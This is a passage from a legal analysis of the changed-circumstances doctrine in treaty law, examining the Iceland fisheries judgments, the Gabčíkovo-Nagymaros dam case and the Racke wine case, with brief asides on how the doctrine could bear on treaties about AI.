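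Iceland also argued that the law had changed. In 1961 many governments still contested a twelve-mile fishing zone, but by 1971 such zones were common and Britain had one too. Iceland had therefore accepted the Court's jurisdiction in exchange for a zone it could now have had without that concession. The prime minister told the Althing that Iceland would probably not have made the agreement if it had known how things would develop.

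### How the Court answered

The Court ruled by fourteen votes to one that it could hear the case. It accepted that a change in the law can sometimes justify ending a treaty, but said that Iceland had described the bargain too narrowly. The two governments had agreed on twelve miles and also on a way to settle any later claim to more, which was still needed. Iceland had also already received its benefits, since Britain had recognized the zone and the baselines, and its boats had left. The Court thought it "particularly inadmissible" for a state to take such benefits and then end the obligations it had accepted in exchange.

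Fitzmaurice compared Iceland to a buyer who is annoyed that prices have fallen since the purchase but is not entitled to a refund. Padilla Nervo objected that a state could not owe anything in return for recognition of its own right. That would be a good answer if the right had been clear in 1961, but a conference on the law of the sea had failed by one vote to agree on fishing limits the year before, so the certainty Iceland gained from the agreement was valuable at the time.

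The Court began its discussion of fishing technology by accepting that a fundamental change of circumstances can be a ground for leaving a treaty. It treated Article 62, which was not yet in force, as in many respects a statement of existing customary law.

The Court read Iceland's appeal to vital interests as its reason for considering the change fundamental. It noted that this matched the traditional view, but did not say whether it agreed with that view. It also declined to decide whether Iceland or Britain was right about the trawlers, because the only question at this stage was whether Iceland still had to accept the Court's jurisdiction.

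The answer therefore depended on whether the change had transformed that one obligation. The Court said a change must increase the burden so much that performance becomes "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". In 1961 Iceland had promised to let the Court decide any dispute about an extension beyond twelve miles, and the dispute Britain brought in 1972 was of that kind. The Court found that the obligation "has remained precisely what it was in 1961".

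Iceland could still use the argument about technology on the merits, when the Court would decide whether the 50-mile limit was lawful. If better trawlers threatened the fish, that might help to justify a wider zone, but the same facts could not also be a reason to stop the Court from considering them. Fitzmaurice said that they were arguments for a hearing, and that only a change affecting how the clause worked could release Iceland from it. He gave the example of the United Nations turning the Court into a body that mixed law with conciliation. He also rejected the complaint that the obligation had become too onerous. He said this could only mean that Iceland had more to lose from an adverse ruling than in 1961, which does not entitle a state to avoid one.

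Under this test, a state must show that the burden of its promise has changed, not just that the world has. Even if everything Iceland said about the trawlers was true and its fishing industry was in serious danger, its duty under the clause was still to send lawyers to The Hague and accept the result. Likewise, a government that says AI has overturned the military balance still has to show what the treaty now requires it to do that the treaty did not require before. India's later claim about advances in dam technology since the Indus Waters Treaty raises the same difficulty.

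The word "burden" leaves some room for argument. The work needed to keep a promise can presumably grow until the promise is a different one, as when a duty to clear a ditch comes to require an excavator. It is less clear whether the promise also changes when the task stays the same and only the harm from being bound by it grows. Fitzmaurice's answer about the consequences of losing in court suggests that such harm does not count, but he was discussing a duty to go to court. A duty to stay disarmed while a rival gains a new weapon is a harder case, because the danger comes directly from doing what the treaty requires.

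### Whether the Court split the treaty

The Court applied the changed-circumstances test only to the clause of the 1961 agreement that gave it jurisdiction. Padilla Nervo thought that jurisdiction and merits were "interdependent" in this case, and his point can be developed into a serious objection. The Court had called the clause an indispensable condition of the whole agreement, which Iceland could not separate from the rest. Under the Vienna Convention, too, a state usually invokes changed circumstances against a whole treaty. If the clause and the fishing terms were a single bargain, it seems artificial to ask only whether the clause had changed. Testing the clause alone also makes it almost certain that the test will fail, since a duty to appear before a court hardly ever turns into a different kind of task. Padilla Nervo feared that Britain's right to sue would then last forever, whatever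 happened to fishing or to the law.

The best reply comes from a case the Court had decided the year before, about the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel. The Court said that if a state could defeat a treaty's dispute clauses merely by alleging that the treaty was no longer in operation, all such clauses "would become potentially a dead letter". Fitzmaurice applied this to Iceland. When one party says that a treaty has ended and the other denies it, somebody has to decide who is right, and the parties had already agreed who that would be. The dispute clause therefore remains in force long enough for the court to rule. The other terms are not protected in the same way, because the court may still hold that the treaty has ended. Separating the dispute clause from the rest of the treaty settles only who decides, and on that point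 the reply seems convincing.

The separation was also less artificial than it looks, because Article 62 covers obligations still to be performed, and most of the 1961 agreement had been carried out. Iceland had given notice of the extension, so its main remaining duty was to go to court. But Britain argued in its pleadings that the agreement would hold until Britain consented to a wider limit or the Court approved one, which implies that Iceland also had to stay at twelve miles in the meantime. The Court never considered whether heavier fishing had transformed that second obligation. Iceland could have argued that leaving the outer waters open to a modern fleet was a much bigger concession than leaving them open to the boats of 1961. Britain would have answered that staying at twelve miles was the same act however many fish its trawlers caught. Britain's answer fits the Court's wording better.

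A dispute clause can still expire under its own terms, for example if the parties agreed to it only for a fixed period. The Court also left open whether a state may withdraw from a general promise to litigate any future dispute. The 1961 clause was harder to withdraw from because it covered a specific kind of dispute that both governments had expected. A treaty on AI could contain a similar clause, sending disputes about new capabilities to a named tribunal. A state could then hardly cite a breakthrough as a reason to avoid the tribunal, because the breakthrough would be the event that triggered the clause.

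Britain argued for a general rule that changed circumstances never end a treaty automatically. Under this rule, a state could only call for termination and, if the other side objected, refer the question to a body with power to decide it. The Court did not adopt the rule, saying that the 1961 notes already supplied the procedure in this case. Most treaties provide no such procedure, and the judgment does not create one for them.

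### What happened at sea

Iceland ignored the Court throughout. In August 1972 the Court had ordered it not to enforce the new limit against British boats while the case continued, and had told Britain to keep its annual catch to 170,000 tons. Nobody disputed that Britain complied. Iceland replied that the order did not bind it and began enforcing the limit soon after 1 September. Hansard (1973) records that five days after the 1973 judgment, the minister Julian Amery told the British Parliament that Iceland, as a member of the United Nations, was obliged to accept the Court's decisions. The obligation had no visible effect, and incidents between British and Icelandic vessels became more frequent. Britain sent warships inside the 50-mile line.

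In November 1973 the two prime ministers reached a two-year interim agreement, without prejudice to either side's legal position. It was based on an expected British catch of about 130,000 tons a year, so by defying the Court's order Iceland had obtained a limit well below the one the order set.

The International Court of Justice decided the merits on 25 July 1974. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1974), it held by ten votes to four that Iceland could not enforce the 50-mile limit against Britain or exclude its boats unilaterally. The judges treated the 1961 agreement as valid and in force and did not return to the plea of changed circumstances. Humphrey Waldock, another former rapporteur, who had by then joined the Court, broadly agreed with the judgment but thought it gave the 1961 agreement too little importance (*Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Humphrey Waldock*,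 1974).

The heavier fishing that new technology made possible did not release Iceland from the treaty, but it did strengthen Iceland's claim to the fish. As the International Court of Justice understood the law of the sea, a coastal state that depended heavily on fishing had a preferential right to a larger share of the catch in nearby waters. This right applied only once fishing had become so intensive that states had to limit and divide the catch to preserve the stocks. The Court thought that Iceland's waters appeared to have reached this point, and noted that Britain itself accepted the need to limit catches of cod and haddock. It ordered the two governments to negotiate shares that took account of Iceland's dependence on fishing, Britain's long use of the grounds and the need for conservation.

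The judges added that their ruling could not stop either country from benefiting if the law later changed. The law was already moving in Iceland's direction, and Padilla Nervo had counted nine states that claimed exclusive fishing rights out to 200 miles. Iceland made the same claim in October 1975, shortly before the interim agreement expired. After another winter of collisions, Britain settled in June 1976 for an agreement that let about two dozen of its trawlers fish inside the new limit for six months.

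Iceland lost in court twice and still got more than the 50 miles it had asked for. It had no navy and was far weaker than Britain, so the kind of power Russia had in 1870 cannot explain its success. But it was willing to keep up the confrontation, and a growing number of coastal states wanted the same rule. The plea of changed circumstances gave Iceland a public justification for acting before the law changed, but did not release it from its treaty obligations.

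## Hungary and the Danube dams, 1997: the leading judgment

The International Court of Justice applied the rule on changed circumstances to a single clause in Iceland's case, and to a whole treaty in *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary had tried to leave an agreement with Czechoslovakia to dam the Danube, citing new scientific knowledge among other changes, and lost. The judgment has become the leading one on Article 62, and a tribunal followed it in 2026 in the dispute over the Indus Waters Treaty.

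### One system with two dams

Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both then under communist governments, signed the treaty on 16 September 1977. They wanted electricity, better navigation and flood protection on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. The treaty described the works as "a single and indivisible operational system", and each part depended on the others. A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would hold the river back in a large reservoir and send most of the water down a canal through Czechoslovak territory to a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo. The station would run in peak mode, storing water for much of the day and releasing it through the turbines when demand for electricity was highest. The releases would make the river rise and fall sharply, so a smaller dam at Nagymaros, about 120 kilometres downstream in Hungary, would even out the level. The two states would split the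 costs and the electricity equally and jointly own the main works.

The treaty had no withdrawal clause. Disputes went to delegates of the two governments and then to the governments themselves, but not to a court or arbitrator. The treaty's three environmental articles required the parties to ensure that the works did not impair water quality (Article 15), to protect nature (Article 19) and to protect fishing (Article 20). Articles 15 and 19 left the means to a Joint Contractual Plan, a detailed technical document that the parties could revise as they went along.

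Work began in 1978. In 1983 the parties agreed to slow it down at Hungary's request, mainly for economic reasons, and in February 1989 they agreed to speed it up again. Three months later, after intense criticism at home, the Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros. It stopped preparations for closing the river at Dunakiliti in July and abandoned Nagymaros altogether in October. By spring 1989 builders had finished 90 per cent of the Dunakiliti dam and 85 per cent of the Gabčíkovo dam. At Nagymaros they had built only some dykes and a temporary dam to keep the construction site dry.

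Hungary's main concern was its drinking water. Two thirds of Budapest's supply came from wells that draw river water through the gravel of the banks, and Hungary expected the Nagymaros dam to erode the riverbed and damage these wells. It also expected groundwater levels to fall in the Szigetköz, a wetland region beside the stretch of river that the canal would bypass. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences concluded that nobody knew enough about the consequences, and that building to the original plan was therefore an unacceptable risk.

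Czechoslovakia had a nearly finished power station and no water to run it. Its new president called the project a "totalitarian, gigomaniac monument", but added that the power station already existed. Engineers devised a plan, known as Variant C, to run the station without Hungary's help. They would dam the Danube at Čunovo, where both banks belonged to Czechoslovakia, ten kilometres upstream of Dunakiliti. Construction started in November 1991. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end six days later. Czechoslovakia began closing the river on 23 October and soon diverted between 80 and 90 per cent of the Danube's water into the canal.

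Hungary applied to the International Court the same day but acknowledged that the Court had no jurisdiction. The case went ahead only because the European Commission mediated and both sides agreed to submit it. Slovakia became independent in January 1993 and took over the project. That April, it signed a special agreement with Hungary in which both promised to accept the judgment as binding.

### The four changes

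Hungary gave the Court five reasons why its notice had ended the treaty: necessity, impossibility of performance, a fundamental change of circumstances, Czechoslovakia's material breach, and new rules of environmental law. The Vienna Convention did not apply directly, because both states had ratified it after the 1977 treaty, so the Court relied on the matching customary rules. It dealt with changed circumstances in one paragraph, 104, which considers four changes.

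Hungary argued that the treaty had been a "vehicle" for socialist integration, the merging of the communist states' economies, which had ended by 1992. Both countries had also become market economies. The Court agreed that the political situation had been relevant when the parties made the treaty. But it said that the treaty was about energy, floods and navigation, and that political conditions were not linked closely enough to its object and purpose to be an essential basis of the parties' consent. It said the same of the economic system.

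This is the most debatable step in the paragraph, because Article 62 concerns why the parties consented, and states can sign a treaty for reasons that have little to do with its stated purpose. Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, writes that the two countries developed the project under pressure from the Soviet Union and Comecon, the organization that coordinated the socialist economies. Without that pressure they might have made a very different treaty, which on Árnadóttir's reading is enough to show an essential basis of their consent.

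But the Court's approach is easier to apply. A judge can find a treaty's purpose in its text, whereas the motives of a fallen government are hard to establish. If those motives counted, a change of regime would put many treaties in doubt. Hungary would have lost on this point anyway, because the end of communism did not change what the treaty required it to build.

The Court conceded that the project might have looked less profitable in 1992 than in 1977, but found no evidence that profits were bound to fall so far that the parties' obligations "would have been radically transformed as a result". This wording is odd, since profitability is not an obligation. Read literally, it leaves open whether a treaty could become so unprofitable that its duties count as transformed, even though nobody has to do anything new. That is perhaps less strange for a joint investment than for other treaties,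 since paying for half of a power station that will earn money is arguably a different undertaking from paying for half of one that never will. The Court did not explain how large a loss would be enough, and a state that says AI has made an old economic treaty worthless could take only slight encouragement from the passage.

The two remaining changes were progress in environmental knowledge and new environmental norms. Hungary said that together they had turned a treaty consistent with protecting nature into "a prescription for environmental disaster". The Court did not consider either development "completely unforeseen", and it said that Articles 15, 19 and 20 of the treaty had been designed to accommodate change.

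The Court concluded that the changes would not radically transform the remaining obligations, "either individually or collectively". Hungary had asked it to consider their cumulative effect, and the Court seems to have accepted that several changes could in principle add up to a fundamental one. Finally, the Court took the negative and conditional wording of Article 62 to show that the stability of treaty relations requires courts to allow the plea only in exceptional cases.

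Hungary had also complained that Variant C replaced a joint system with a unilateral one. The Court did not discuss this as a separate change of circumstances. A state cannot plead a change that results from its own breach, and this rule would have been an obstacle for Hungary, since Czechoslovakia had gone ahead alone because Hungary had stopped building.

### How the treaty could absorb new knowledge

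Articles 15 and 19 set goals but left the parties to agree on the means in the Joint Contractual Plan, which they had often amended before 1989. For example, the plan guaranteed the old riverbed at least 50 cubic metres of water per second, and 200 when needed in the growing season. If scientists had found that the wetlands needed more, the parties could have agreed on a higher figure without amending the treaty. The Court held that the two articles obliged the parties to take new environmental norms into consideration whenever they agreed on such details.

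These provisions hurt Hungary's case. They were evidence that the parties had expected knowledge and standards to develop, which made it hard to call the developments unforeseen. They also made adaptation part of the original promise. A state that has agreed to keep adjusting a project to protect the river cannot easily say that having to adjust it has transformed its obligations. Negotiators who add a clause like this to keep a treaty up to date therefore also make it harder for a party to leave on the ground of changed circumstances.

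Every adjustment needed both sides' agreement, which was the arrangement's weakness. By 1992 Hungary insisted that work stop before anyone studied the environmental effects, and Czechoslovakia refused to stop. The articles could have accommodated the new science but had not done so.

The Court gave a partial answer when it considered whether Czechoslovakia had broken the treaty. It said that the articles required both parties to be willing to discuss environmental risks in good faith. Hungary claimed that Czechoslovakia had refused to do this, but the Court did not find enough evidence of a consistent refusal and held that the failure to agree could not be blamed on one party alone. This suggests that a state whose partner blocks every adjustment should plead material breach instead of changed circumstances. The Court did say that negotiations are not meaningful if a party insists on its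 own position without contemplating any change to it. But a government can attend every meeting and concede nothing, and its unwillingness to change would be hard to prove from minutes and diplomatic notes. An adjustment clause in a treaty on a fast-moving technology would work much better if a third party could break a deadlock.

### Whether a change must be "completely unforeseen"

Article 62 requires that the parties did not foresee the change. The Court added the word "completely", which can seem to set a stricter test, under which even a vague expectation defeats the plea. Such a test would almost abolish the plea for technological change, since every government expects technology to advance.

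That is probably not what the Court meant. A few lines later it restated the condition, saying only that a fundamental change "must have been unforeseen". The earlier phrase reads more naturally as a comment on the evidence, since parties who wrote three articles on protecting the river had plainly thought about the subject. The result did not depend on this comment, because the Court also found that none of the changes had transformed the obligations.

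Dropping the word "completely" does not solve Hungary's problem. In 1977 the parties foresaw that the environment would need protection and that the means of protecting it might have to change. Nothing in the judgment suggests that they foresaw the specific dangers Hungary later described, and Hungary told the Court that the studies made before the treaty were inadequate. But the Court treated it as enough that the parties foresaw the general kind of change, at least in a treaty with provisions for adapting to it.

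The outcome of a similar argument about AI could therefore depend on how broadly a court describes the change. Everybody foresees that AI will improve, but few may foresee that a particular capability will arrive in a particular year and upset a military balance. The Danube judgment supports the broad description when a treaty provides for new developments. It offers much less guidance for a treaty without such provisions, where a court would need other evidence of what the parties expected.

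### Necessity and impossibility

Hungary's main defence for stopping work in 1989 was what it called a state of ecological necessity. Both sides accepted the conditions the International Law Commission had drafted for this defence, and the Court held that they reflected customary law. A state relying on it must have had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It must not have seriously damaged an essential interest of the other state, and it must not have contributed to the emergency.

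The Court readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, but it held that Hungary had not shown a peril, because serious uncertainty about a danger does not establish that the danger exists. A distant peril can count as imminent only if it is already clear that it is certain and inevitable. In June 1989 the Academy's committee had written that a trustworthy forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were finished.

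Hungary also had the options of discharging gravel into the river below Nagymaros to limit erosion and treating river water for Budapest to drink. The Court acknowledged that treatment would have cost more but did not accept this as an excuse. It also found that Hungary had helped cause any emergency. Hungary itself said that scientific knowledge had advanced significantly by 1989, yet it had asked that year for the work to go faster.

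Even a successful plea of necessity could not have ended the treaty. Hungary argued that a temporary necessity had become permanent once Czechoslovakia pressed on with Variant C. The Court replied that necessity only excuses a state from responsibility for failing to perform. The treaty may lie dormant during the emergency, but the duty to perform revives as soon as the emergency ends. Hungary also accepted that it would have had to compensate its partner even if its plea had succeeded. A government frightened by a rival's AI would face the same limits. It would also struggle to show that a peril existed while experts disagreed about the danger.

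Hungary's plea of impossibility relied on an unusual reading of Article 61. Hungary argued that the indispensable object that had disappeared was the legal arrangement itself, a joint investment consistent with protecting the environment. The Court observed that states at the Vienna conference had refused to extend the article even to a state whose serious financial difficulties made certain payments impossible. It did not decide whether a legal arrangement could ever be an "object", because this one had not disappeared. Articles 15, 19 and 20 of the dam treaty still allowed the parties to rebalance economic and ecological needs through negotiation. If joint operation was no longer possible, that was originally because Hungary had not built most of its share, and a state cannot invoke Article 61 when its own breach caused the impossibility.

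Hungary's argument about material breach failed largely because of timing. The Court held, by nine votes to six, that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build Variant C, since it could still have abandoned the works until it dammed the river. It also held, by ten votes to five, that putting the scheme into operation was unlawful, because taking control of a shared river was too severe a response to Hungary's breach to be a lawful countermeasure. But the diversion began five months after Hungary gave notice in May 1992, so Hungary had no such breach to rely on at the time. The Court added that Hungary had prejudiced its right to terminate by breaking the treaty first.

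Hungary's six days' notice was a further problem. Both sides agreed that the procedural rules in Articles 65 to 67 of the Vienna Convention at least generally reflect customary law. The Court said that these rules contain principles based on a duty to act in good faith, and that the parties should settle the length of any notice through consultation. This suggests that states that have never joined the Convention must also consult before leaving a treaty.

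The Court also rejected Hungary's last argument, that new environmental law prevented it from performing the treaty. Neither side claimed that any of the new rules were peremptory, and the Court held that the parties could apply them through Articles 15, 19 and 20 of the treaty.

The Court found, by eleven votes to four, that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. Hungary had argued that a treaty between two states cannot survive once both have repudiated it. The Court answered that the parties had largely carried out the treaty, at great cost, and that letting a state set aside such a treaty because both sides had broken it would set a disturbing precedent. The two states could still end it by agreement.

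### A treaty in force and a dam never built

The treaty was still in force, but the Court did not order Hungary to build the Nagymaros dam. By 1997 the Gabčíkovo station had been running for nearly five years on water from the smaller reservoir at Čunovo. It ran continuously instead of in peak mode, and both states had effectively given up peak operation. The Nagymaros dam was meant to even out the surges from peak operation, so the Court saw no point in building it. It said that ordering the original works built and those at Čunovo demolished would be "altogether out of touch with reality".

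The Court told the two states to negotiate how best to achieve the treaty's aims. Unless they agreed otherwise, they had to run the works at Čunovo jointly, and Hungary had to pay its share of the costs if it wanted its share of the benefits. They also had to reassess the power station's environmental effects using current standards and settle on a satisfactory amount of water for the old riverbed. Each owed the other compensation for its unlawful acts, though the Court suggested that they could cancel their claims against each other.

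This outcome seems at first to conflict with paragraph 104, where the Court held that no change of circumstances had radically transformed the obligations still to be performed. Yet the Court went on to say that events had overtaken the obligation to finish the original works. It explained that the parties had themselves treated the terms as negotiable. Hungary wanted to abandon Nagymaros, and Czechoslovakia had said it was willing to consider limiting or even excluding peak operation. The Court also held that good faith requires states to apply a treaty reasonably and to put its purpose ahead of its literal wording.

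The explanation is sound, because an obligation that both sides have stopped insisting on is different from one that only one state wants to escape. But some of the facts that made Nagymaros pointless came from unlawful conduct, including Hungary's refusal to build and Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river. The Court insisted that such facts do not determine the law, but it took them into account when it decided what the states should do next. Hungary therefore remained bound by the treaty but avoided the dam it had first objected to. It might have avoided the dam without breaking the treaty, since Czechoslovakia had offered in October 1989 to negotiate limits on peak operation and more time for Nagymaros.

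### Criticism and defence

Much of the criticism has concerned the environment rather than Article 62. Nagy, who was counsel for Hungary and does not claim to be impartial, argues that the Court passed over the precautionary principle, the duty to assess environmental impacts and the interests of future generations. He thinks it could have decided differently if states had accepted these ideas by 1997, but grants that they had not yet done so. His argument is strongest on necessity, where a precautionary approach would have reduced the certainty that Hungary had to show. It helps less with Hungary's attempt to end the treaty, because necessity cannot end a treaty, however low the standard of proof. The parties could also have taken precautions under the treaty's Articles 15 and 19.

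Malgosia Fitzmaurice, in *The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Case and Water Law*, reports a related criticism by Leslie-Anne Duvic-Paoli, who thinks the Court failed to separate the high level of risk that a state must show to plead necessity from the lower level at which environmental law requires states to prevent harm. A danger too uncertain to excuse Hungary's breach might still have been serious enough to require preventive action. This seems right, and it suggests a remedy within the treaty, since the parties could have taken such action together while remaining bound by it.

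Fitzmaurice also reports that scholars generally think the Court clarified many questions but left others open, including how the law of treaties relates to the law of state responsibility. The judges kept the two apart, using the first to decide whether the treaty was in force and the second to decide the consequences of breaking it. She herself praises the Court's approach to shared rivers as very forward-looking.

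Alain Pellet, one of Slovakia's lawyers, later defended the view that this was "first of all a treaty law case", and the Court largely treated it as one. Both sides submitted an enormous amount of scientific evidence, but the Court decided that it did not need to determine whose science was better. As with Iceland's claims about trawlers, it could rule on changed circumstances without doing so.

Later events have not settled the scientific argument either. According to Nagy, most of the risks linked to Nagymaros never materialized, because nobody built the dam. The river became much cleaner after socialist heavy industry collapsed and European Union rules took effect, which reduced the threat to the groundwater. But he also says that the sudden diversion of the river "wreaked havoc in the ecosystems" and that the artificial water supply cannot maintain the conditions from before construction.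 Variant C works differently from the 1977 design, so its effects do not show whether the original project would have caused the damage Hungary feared.

### What the two states did next

The two governments had agreed that either could return to the Court if, after six months, they had not settled how to carry out the judgment. Slovakia did so on 3 September 1998, complaining that Hungary was unwilling to implement the judgment. Negotiations then resumed, and the request stayed on the Court's list for almost nineteen years. The International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (2017) records that Slovakia withdrew the request in summer 2017, that Hungary did not object, and that both states reserved the right to ask for a further judgment.

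By 2022, Hungary and Slovakia had still not begun the joint operation that the Court called for. Nagy wrote that year that Slovakia fully controlled water management and navigation in the canal, and that Hungary received no compensation for its share of the river's power.

The division of the water became urgent again in August 2026, when drought brought the Danube to record lows. CBS News' *Record-low Danube River levels put Hungary's only nuclear plant on brink* reported that three of the four units at the Paks nuclear plant were out of operation and the fourth was running at about half power. Hungary asked Slovakia to release more water from Gabčíkovo. According to ta3's *Nízky Dunaj vyvoláva spor* (2026), the Slovak environment minister, Tomáš Taraba, said his country could not spare any more and described the existing flow of 400 cubic metres per second as Slovakia's international obligation.

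A day later, Rádio RSI English's *Slovakia Continues Water Support for Hungary* reported that, according to the Hungarian foreign minister, Slovakia had promised to maintain that flow. If rain reached Slovakia first, Hungary would have priority for any extra water. The promised flow matches the annual average in the two states' temporary agreement of April 1995, which was due to expire fourteen days after the judgment. Hungary still has no dam at Nagymaros and still has to ask Slovakia for more water during a drought.

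## The European Community and Yugoslavia, 1998: a plea that was upheld

In 1998, less than nine months after Hungary lost in The Hague, the Court of Justice of the European Communities upheld the suspension of a treaty on the ground of changed circumstances. The case, *A. Racke (External relations)*, concerned a German company's customs bill for Yugoslav wine. The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had stopped applying a trade agreement with Yugoslavia when the country fell into war, and the company argued that this was unlawful.

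### The wine and the war

The Community's member states and Yugoslavia signed the Cooperation Agreement in Belgrade on 2 April 1980. As amended in 1987, it provided for reduced customs duties on up to 545,000 hectolitres of Yugoslav wine a year. The agreement had no end date, but under Article 60 either side could leave on six months' notice.

On 4 October 1991 the warring parties in Yugoslavia agreed to a ceasefire in The Hague. The Community warned that it would end its cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia if they did not observe the ceasefire, but the fighting continued. On 11 November the Council, which represents the member states' governments, suspended the agreement with immediate effect. Its stated reason was that the hostilities and their consequences for trade were "a radical change in the conditions" under which the Community and Yugoslavia had concluded the agreement. A regulation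 of the same date withdrew the tariff concessions from 15 November.

Two weeks later the Council also denounced the agreement under Article 60, which required six months' notice. *Council denounces EEC-Yugoslavia Cooperation Agreement*, a notice from the European Commission's research information service, CORDIS, dates the denunciation to 25 November, so the notice period would have run until late May 1992. Like Roosevelt in 1941, the Council had pleaded changed circumstances to get out at once when the treaty offered a slower way. The Court did not discuss whether this was allowed, but by upholding the suspension it implied that the slower exit did not rule out the plea.

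The company, A. Racke, had been importing wine from Kosovo since November 1990 and storing it in a customs warehouse, where importers can keep goods before paying duty. On 7 May 1992, during the notice period, it released the wine for sale and claimed the reduced rate. The customs office in Mainz demanded the full rate because the wine came from Serbia.

A German finance court sided with Racke over the wine it had imported before 15 November 1991. For the rest of the wine, the court held that the war was a fundamental change that justified the suspension. Racke appealed to the Federal Finance Court, which thought the war and the break-up of Yugoslavia had changed the circumstances underlying the parties' consent, but doubted that they had radically altered the obligations in what was essentially an economic agreement. In 1996 it asked the Court of Justice whether the regulation was valid.

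### Why a company could invoke the rule

The rule on changed circumstances governs relations between states, so a wine importer's right to use it is not obvious. The Court reasoned that an agreement between the Community and an outside country becomes part of Community law, and that the wine provision was precise enough for importers to rely on directly. The Community also has to respect customary international law when it uses its powers. A company with rights under an agreement may therefore challenge a regulation suspending them on the ground that it broke the customary rules on treaties. The Court had to rely on custom because the Vienna Convention did not bind the Community, and not all of its members were parties to it.

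The Council argued that it did not matter whether the suspension was lawful. International law does not prescribe a remedy for an unlawful suspension, it said, so the Community might owe Yugoslavia damages while the agreement stayed suspended. The Court disagreed, reasoning that if the regulation was invalid, the concessions would remain part of Community law until the Community ended the agreement lawfully, and Racke would get its reduced rate.

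The Council could have avoided most of this argument by waiting for the United Nations Security Council to act. *Derecho comunitario, derecho de los tratados y sanciones económicas* (Castillo de la Torre, 2021) is a commentary on the case by a lawyer on the Court's staff. He points out that the Community's later measures against Yugoslavia carried out Security Council resolutions, which override ordinary customary law. The November 1991 suspension predated those resolutions, so it needed a separate justification.

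### Review for manifest error

The Court said that the rules on changed circumstances were complex and some of their concepts imprecise, so it would ask only whether the Council had made "manifest errors of assessment" in applying them. To win, Racke had to show that the Council was obviously wrong, not just probably wrong.

In the Danube case, the judges in The Hague reached their own conclusion on each condition. Castillo de la Torre observes that the Court of Justice decided for itself what the essential basis of the agreement was, since that depended mostly on reading the text, but deferred to the Council on whether the obligations had changed, which he regards as a more factual and technical question. He adds that national courts generally give governments similar discretion in foreign affairs.

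A national court reviewing its own government's claim about an AI breakthrough would have at least as much reason to defer. The legal concepts would be just as imprecise, and much of the evidence about a rival's systems would probably be secret.

### Peace as the basis of a trade agreement

In the preamble to the Cooperation Agreement, the parties resolved to expand their trade and improve the welfare of their populations, and referred to more harmonious economic relations. Article 1 set the aim of "overall cooperation" that would contribute to Yugoslavia's economic and social development and strengthen relations between the parties. The Court inferred that an objective this wide required peace in Yugoslavia, which it called indispensable for neighbourly relations, and institutions able to carry out the cooperation throughout Yugoslav territory.

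The International Court of Justice had held that political conditions were not closely enough connected with a treaty about a dam. Both courts looked for a treaty's basis in its stated purpose, and they reached different results largely because the two treaties had different purposes. A dam can serve its purpose under communism or capitalism, but a programme for developing a whole country's economy needs a functioning government there. A treaty with broad aims therefore rests on more assumptions than a narrow one, so a state that wants to leave has more grounds to argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed.

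The reasoning is still rather loose. None of the passages the Court quoted mentions peace. The Court described peace and institutions as essential for "initiating and pursuing" the cooperation, whereas Article 62 asks what was essential to the parties' consent. Almost any treaty is easier to carry out in peacetime, so a test based on what cooperation needs would exclude very little. But the conclusion seems right. The Community would hardly have signed the same agreement in 1980 with a federation in civil war, and even the German judges who doubted the suspension accepted this point.

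### Whether the obligations had changed

The Court was much more generous on the second condition. The Council had stated that the war was a radical change in the conditions under which the parties had concluded the agreement, and the Court quoted this and found no manifest error in it. But the rule requires a radical transformation of the obligations still to be performed, and the Council addressed obligations only by stating that the hostilities called the application of the agreement into question.

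Racke argued that some trade with Yugoslavia was continuing and that the Community could have gone on granting the concessions. The Court accepted both points but agreed with Francis Jacobs, its Advocate General (an adviser who gives an independent opinion before the judges rule), that a party can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances even if it could still perform the treaty. It added that "there was no point" in granting preferences to stimulate trade while Yugoslavia was breaking up.

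The reply about impossibility is correct, since impossibility is a separate ground with its own article. The remark about pointlessness is harder to defend. In Iceland's case, the International Court had asked whether the burden of performance had become essentially different from what was originally promised. Charging a lower duty on a consignment of wine from Kosovo was the same act in 1992 as before the war, though the Community had less reason to do it. Castillo de la Torre calls the European Court's reasoning difficult to object to, but on this condition the German judges' doubt looks better founded.

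The best defence of the result is that the agreement covered far more than tariffs. The Community had promised to cooperate with one federal state across its whole territory, but by late 1991 this increasingly meant dealing with separate republics, some of them at war. Zrilič similarly suggests that the Court based its finding on the country's dissolution and not on the war alone. The Court's remark about Yugoslavia breaking up supports this, although the Council cited hostilities in 1991 and did not mention dissolution. If Zrilič is right, the case concerns the disappearance of a treaty partner, which is much rarer than a war.

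The Council's next steps are also hard to reconcile with the idea that preferences had become pointless. On 2 December 1991 it granted Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Macedonia and Slovenia essentially the same terms for certain products. In February 1992 it added Montenegro and extended the concessions to wine, again with a quota of 545,000 hectolitres. Serbia received none of these concessions. The Community evidently thought that trade with most of the former federation was still worth encouraging, and in October 1991 it had threatened restrictive measures against whichever parties broke the ceasefire. The suspension therefore looks at least partly like a sanction. The Court did not consider whether a government may impose a sanction by invoking changed circumstances.

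The Court also did not ask whether the parties had foreseen the change. It quoted the paragraph of Article 62 that requires the change to have been unforeseen, but then listed only two conditions, essential basis and radical transformation. Racke would have struggled to show that anyone in 1980 had expected the war, so the omission probably made no difference here, but it could in a case about technology.

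### Suspension without notice

The Council had not sent Yugoslavia the written notification that Article 65 of the Vienna Convention requires, or waited three months for objections. The Court pointed to the Community's public warnings in October. It said that even if these fell short of Article 65, the article's "specific procedural requirements" are not part of customary law and so did not bind the Community.

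In the Danube case, the International Court had derived a duty to consult from good faith. The Court of Justice quoted that judgment on how exceptional the plea is, but not on procedure. The two rulings are compatible if custom requires a state to give warning and listen to the reply, but does not prescribe a form of notice or a three-month wait. Castillo de la Torre quotes the Spanish scholar Antonio Remiro Brotóns in support of roughly this position. Castillo de la Torre also says that most scholars agree with the Court of Justice about the formal requirements, and cites Philippe Cahier as a dissenter.

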